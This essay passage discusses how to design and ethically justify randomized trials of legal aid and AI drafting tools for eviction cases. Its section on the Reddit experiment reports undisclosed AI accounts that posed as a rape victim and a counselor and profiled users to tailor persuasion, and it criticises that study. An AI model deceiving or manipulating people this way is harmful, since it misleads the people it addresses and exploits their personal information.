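Before a tool affects anyone, an organization can run it on real cases without acting on its output, which *Risk-based test framework* calls a shadow deployment. The Los Angeles court could run the Default Assistant on every request for a month while its attorneys worked as usual, and lawyers could then study the cases where the assistant and the attorneys disagreed. This would catch errors and show how common serious defects are, which the researchers need to know to calculate the size of the trial.

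Blind ratings collected during the trial can help explain its result. Suppose a tool that helps tenants draft answers to eviction suits doesn't reduce evictions. If raters find the answers from tenants who were offered the tool no better than the control group's, the tool failed at the drafting stage, perhaps because tenants left things out. If the answers were clearly better, the likely explanation is that judges, landlords or the law kept them from preventing evictions, or that the trial was too small to detect a reduction.

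Raters have to include tenants who filed nothing, both because a blank answer is a bad one and because the tool can change who files. Suppose 40% of the control group and 50% of the group offered the tool file an answer. The extra 10% are tenants who would otherwise have given up, and their answers may be thin. The average rating of the filed answers could then fall even if the tool improved every one. Comparing only those who filed therefore brings back a selection effect that the lottery had removed.

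A trial that records both ratings and outcomes can also show how far to trust ratings in the future. Once researchers know how much evictions fell when acceptable answers rose by a given amount, they can judge the next version by its ratings and by early results such as answers filed, and repeat the full trial only occasionally. But a trial of a single version gives them only one pair of effects. The Los Angeles notice trial will give nine, because it compares nine combinations with the current notice and measures the effect of each on answers filed and eviction writs. If the notices that increase answers the most also reduce writs the most, counting answers will be a more credible substitute for counting writs.

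Each of those nine effects will be imprecise, however, and they all come from notices and reminders. An AI tool could raise the number of answers just as much while producing worse drafts than what tenants write now. A relationship learned from notices would then predict a benefit that doesn't occur. A court that relies on the shortcut should therefore keep a small control group and check the writs once they are in.

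## The ethics of assigning help at random

Many legal aid lawyers think it is wrong to decide by lottery who gets help. Some of those whom Greiner and Pattanayak approached about running trials called the idea "heartless." When the researchers asked why, they found that a trial made lawyers learn about the people they turned away, which they could usually avoid. "We can see the blood now," said Julie McCormack, who taught at a legal services center. Ordinarily, an office with too few lawyers can open its phone lines for only a few hours, or turn callers away in the first minute, and learn almost nothing about the people it doesn't help. In a trial, the staff must interview people before the draw.

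Greiner and Pattanayak reply that the office would have turned people away anyway. In *Overcoming Obstacles to Experiments in Legal Practice*, Fernandez Lynch, Greiner and Cohen (2020) complain that lawyers and judges are particularly averse to randomized trials. A Harvard Law School interview about the article, published under the same title, records an objection the three often hear, that a trial of legal help is like handing out parachutes at random in a falling plane. Greiner answers that there are sometimes too few parachutes, and that he would not necessarily trust a person to choose who gets one.

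An office may still want to help a tenant with three children before a tenant with none. Greiner and Pattanayak respond that this priority makes sense only if the office's lawyers improve their clients' chances, which hardly anyone had tested. That response is weaker where a trial has since found a large effect, as in Memphis while rental aid lasted. But the office could keep the lottery and give families better odds, then weight the cases to account for the unequal odds, as the Harvard researchers did.

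AI removes much of the scarcity used to justify assigning help at random. Once a tool for drafting eviction answers exists, serving another tenant costs very little. A clinic that needs a volunteer to operate the tool may still have to turn people away, but a group that puts it online doesn't, so it can't cite scarcity as a reason for withholding the tool from half the tenants.

Releasing the tool in stages doesn't solve the problem, because a tenant with ten days to respond can't wait three months for her turn. Researchers could instead let everyone use the tool and randomize only who gets a text message about it. Nobody loses access, but the trial must be much larger. If the message raises use by 20 percentage points, detecting a 5-point effect of use takes about 30,000 people per group in the earlier example, compared with 3,300 when an offer raises use by 60 points. If researchers can't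 recruit that many people, they need a different justification for withholding the tool: nobody knows whether it helps.

### Whose uncertainty counts

*Equipoise* is real uncertainty about which of two options is better for the people in a trial. If it exists, researchers don't knowingly give either group the worse option. Greiner's example is a judge deciding bail with or without a computer-generated risk score, where either method could turn out to be better.

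Individual doctors or lawyers are rarely completely undecided about which option in a trial is better. If each of them had to be, a trial would be unethical wherever the staff had a hunch. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed judging a trial by whether the expert community as a whole is uncertain or divided. This has become the standard answer in medicine, but it doesn't cover cases where a profession agrees on something it has never tested.

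The Practice describes a case in Florida where prosecutors tried to stop a trial of mandatory counseling for men who had abused their partners. They argued that leaving some men out was illegal and unethical because it denied their victims the benefit of the counseling. This assumed that the counseling worked, which the trial was meant to test. The trial went ahead and found no statistically significant difference in rearrests, repeated abuse or attitudes.

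The chief judge of a federal appeals court in New York confidently predicted that its settlement conferences would cut the share of appeals reaching oral argument by 25%, and set 10% as the minimum for success. A first trial found no significant reduction. The chief judge had a second trial stopped early because the court was reluctant to keep exempting cases from the program. The cases already in that trial showed a 9.9% reduction. The Practice counts this as a failure, although the reduction missed the minimum by only 0.1 percentage points. It was still well short of the prediction.

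Confidence that help works should carry more weight when it is based on comparing people who received the help with people who didn't. The Philadelphia divorce trial found such a large effect that assigning the same help by lottery again in that court would be hard to defend. Experts also don't need a trial to reject a tool that gives the wrong filing deadline.

Even after a drafting tool has passed expert review, it is uncertain whether the tool helps the people who use it, and it could harm them. Tenants in Arizona who received self-help materials ended up owing their landlords more. In a trial of an AI tool, the control group may likewise end up better off.

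The people in the trial may also care about things that experts leave out. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, give the example of trials that compared removing a breast with removing only the tumor. Doctors could be unsure which operation worked better while a patient strongly and reasonably preferred one. A tenant might similarly prefer a quick settlement to a better chance of winning in court.

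### People who object to experiments

Meyer and colleagues found that many people object to comparing two policies even when they accept either one alone. In their first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent infections. Some read that he had safety steps printed on doctors' badges, some that he put up posters, and some that he randomly assigned patients to one or the other. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35, and the experiment 2.74.

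The pattern appeared in most of the 16 studies, which had 5,873 participants in all, and health care workers reacted much as the public did. In the four studies where the researchers coded people's reasons, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made that complaint, although in both cases the director imposed an untested practice on people without asking them.

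Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that this can happen even if people don't dislike experiments. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that assigns them at random is unacceptable to 60%. The experiment should therefore be compared with the policy each person likes less. Dietvorst and colleagues made this comparison for seven of the nine scenarios and found no aversion, with average ratings of 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policies. They had to estimate the average for the policies by pairing different people's answers, because nobody in the original studies had rated both policies.

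They had a different complaint about the other two scenarios, including the hospital one. Only people who read about the experiment learned that the director could have used both badges and posters, and so was withholding something that might save lives.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower than the policy each person liked less. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. This answers the statistical criticism, though two of the four scenarios were the ones Dietvorst and colleagues considered badly designed. Opinion was also divided, with 44% ranking the experiment worst of the three options and 37% ranking it best.

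People who object to a lottery for lawyers mostly object to one of its two options, having no lawyer. They would also object to that as a policy, so their reaction is not the inconsistency that Meyer and colleagues describe. A trial comparing an AI tool with the court's usual help is closer to what they studied, because many people would accept either one as a policy. A court that expects complaints could try the wording that Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests, telling people that nobody knows which option is better and asking whether they would help find out.

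### What participants are told

Harvard's research ethics committee approved the consent script for the unemployment trial, and the researchers confirmed each caller's agreement by letter. The few callers who refused got a list of other legal services, much as those who lost the draw did. So it seems callers had to join the trial to have any chance of a Harvard student's help. This puts some pressure on people who need a lawyer, although those who refused were no worse off than those who lost the draw.

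Greiner and Pattanayak also ask what a clinic ought to tell its ordinary clients. If representation delays a client's benefits without clearly improving her chances, she may want to know that before she accepts, but the clinic can't tell her unless someone has studied it.

Caspi and Rafkin explain that they had to notify the Memphis tenants who lost the lottery in any case, and that including some information about their rights seemed more ethical than giving them nothing. The information may have made the measured effect of a lawyer slightly smaller. A trial of an AI tool should likewise give the control group the filing deadline, the right form and the phone number of a legal aid office, even if that makes the tool look less useful.

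Caspi told Proof Over Precedent that his team asked tenants to sign up with a lawyer only after they had won the lottery, because otherwise some might have thought they already had a lawyer and stopped looking for one. In Greiner's earlier trials, people signed a conditional agreement before the draw, and one or two misunderstood it despite careful wording. With an online tool, a tenant could similarly fill in a questionnaire, learn that she is in the control group, and still believe she has answered the lawsuit.

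Researchers sometimes can't get consent before a trial begins. A court that has to send every tenant a notice, for example, can't ask for permission before it contacts them. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, sets out conditions for such cases in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge gained should justify the research. Researchers should also tell people as soon as possible afterward and let them withdraw their data. A trial of a clearer court notice could meet these conditions. An AI agent that advises tenants on whether to settle carries more risk, and it can ask for their consent first because it has to talk to them anyway.

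### Landlords, opponents and court staff

A trial of help for tenants may cost a landlord weeks of rent, though he never agreed to take part. Asking for his consent would give one side of a lawsuit a veto over the other side's help, and it could also change the case. Harvard's students sometimes avoided asking an employer for documents because the request might remind him of the hearing and lead him to bring a lawyer. A consent form from the researchers would have carried the same risk.

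Landlords have no right to an opponent without help, and this is a better argument for running a trial without their consent than precedent is. A legal aid office can lawfully help any tenant it likes, and landlords have no more say when it chooses by lottery. According to *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, political scientists have run experiments on voters without their consent since the 1920s, but the first of these told people how to register to vote, which is much milder than changing the course of a lawsuit. Landlords do have a claim to accurate court papers, so a tool that invents defenses wrongs them as well as the tenants. Researchers should count delays and unpaid rent among the outcomes, and should not publish anything that identifies the landlords.

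Hurst adds, in Horizons, that research in a community needs the consent of whoever has authority over it. In an eviction trial, that is the court. The court's permission isn't enough for its staff, though, because a clerk whose supervisor has signed up can't easily refuse. If the trial records how many defects each clerk misses, the court should promise in advance not to use those records to discipline anyone.

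### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts wrote 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, and none disclosed that an AI had written them. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) describes accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

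A second AI read users' posting histories to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the comments could target them personally. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers' instructions to that AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers defended the study by arguing that AI persuasion matters greatly to society and that disclosure would have made the experiment unfeasible. They said they had checked every comment to make sure it was harmless, and they apologized for breaking the forum's rules. The university at first supported publication, calling the insights important and the risks minimal.

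Part of this defense is sound, since people may well react differently to a comment if they know an AI wrote it. But the researchers could have recruited volunteers and told them that some comments might come from an AI, without saying which. They could also have asked the moderators, who say they would have refused, but a likely refusal is a poor reason for not asking. The study also could have tested whether an AI can argue without using a false story about rape.

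The university's ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

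Random assignment had little to do with what went wrong, because the deception would have been objectionable even if the accounts had treated every user alike. Other trials of conversational AI have avoided such deception. The AI job interviewer in the Philippines and Tannenbaum's sales agents both told people they were AI.

### When a trial could endanger people

The asylum trial that Greiner and Pattanayak gave up could have endangered its participants, a worse problem than the cost of interviews. The researchers wanted to know whether people who did not get a lawyer ever applied for asylum. Some of these people were in the United States illegally and had no valid Social Security number, so the researchers could have looked them up only by giving immigration authorities their names, birthdays and perhaps addresses, which might have led to their deportation. Asking for consent would not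 have been a good solution, because people desperate for a lawyer might have accepted a danger that the research created.

An AI agent can endanger clients even without a follow-up. A chat about a client's immigration status leaves a written record, and a text message about a protective order may appear on a phone that the client's abuser checks. Researchers who can't protect these records should leave clients in such situations out of the trial, although the tool then remains untested for them.

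Trials also need a way to end early if the results are bad. A *stopping rule* is a decision, made in advance, about when the researchers will check the results and what would make them stop. If they check five times and stop at the first difference that is significant at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%, so early checks need a stricter threshold. People outside the team should see the interim results, because the developers have an interest in continuing.

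Eviction cases take months, and a trial may enroll its last tenant before courts have decided enough cases to reveal any harm. The rule for stopping a trial should also cover early signs of harm, such as missed deadlines and defaults. Some errors should halt a trial after a single case. If the tool gives one tenant the wrong deadline, the team should switch it off, find the cause and contact everyone else who may have received the same advice.

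### Bad advice and unlicensed practice

A client can sue a lawyer whose carelessness loses her case, but it is less clear whom a tenant can sue over bad advice from an AI tool, since a developer, a legal aid group, a university and a court may all have contributed to it. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* summarizes a 2013 paper by Stéphane Baele that lists accountability for damage among the main ethical problems of social experiments. A consent form doesn't remove that responsibility, and the federal rules that cover much American research forbid consent forms from asking participants to waive their right to sue for negligence.

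A tenant facing eviction needs a remedy faster than a lawsuit can provide one. The partners should agree before the field trial on who will pay for mistakes, and have a lawyer ready to ask the court to set aside any default judgment the tool causes.

American states generally let only licensed lawyers give legal advice. Software that copies a tenant's answers onto a form is less likely to break this rule than an agent that tells her which defense to raise, but it is unclear where legal advice begins. Law360 reports that a researcher named Griffin needed a court's approval for a trial in which trained nonlawyers would advise victims of domestic violence, while the control group would get only information.

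A team testing an AI agent could ask for similar permission or have a licensed lawyer supervise the advice, but a trial with supervision would measure the agent and the lawyer together. If a court allows the agent to advise only 5,000 people, places are scarce again, and a lottery is a fair way to fill them.

### Releasing the tool without a trial

The alternative to a trial is usually to release the tool to everyone and hope it works. *Terracotta*, a paper on experiments in education, points out that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class exposes the students to the same risk of inferior teaching as a controlled experiment would. Meyer (2019) argues in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* that organizations able to randomize their policies often have a duty to do so.

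The strength of that duty depends on how likely the tool is to help. Suppose a county has 47,000 eviction cases a year, about as many as Los Angeles, and will use a tool for three years. Suppose also that offering the tool either lowers the share of tenants who lose their homes by 2 percentage points or raises it by the same amount, both invented effects.

| Choice | If the tool helps | If the tool harms |
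|---|---|---|
| Offer it to everyone for three years | 2,820 fewer evictions | 2,820 more |
| Offer it to a random half for one year, then to everyone or nobody | 2,350 fewer | 470 more |
| Never offer it | No change | No change |

If *p* is the chance that the tool helps, the average number of evictions prevented is 5,640*p* − 2,820 with immediate release and 2,820*p* − 470 with a trial. The trial does better than immediate release if *p* is below 5/6, or about 83%, and better than never offering the tool if *p* is above 1/6. Experts can therefore be fairly confident and still have good reason to run a trial. The range of *p* that favors a trial is narrower if the possible harm is much smaller than the possible benefit, if the results take longer than a year, or if the trial is too small to show reliably whether the tool helps.

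This calculation adds up evictions across everyone, and many critics of experiments object to that. A tenant who thinks the tool is 80% likely to help her would rather have it now than take part in a lottery for the sake of next year's tenants. Baele's list includes Kant's problem of using people merely as a means. Consent is the best answer, because it lets the tenant decide for herself whether to accept the lottery. If the researchers can't ask her, they need to be more uncertain than the 83% suggests.

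The calculation also assumes that someone will act on the result. The appeals court in New York kept its settlement conferences after the first trial found no significant effect. A court that intends to keep an AI tool regardless of the trial's result has no good reason to put tenants in a control group.
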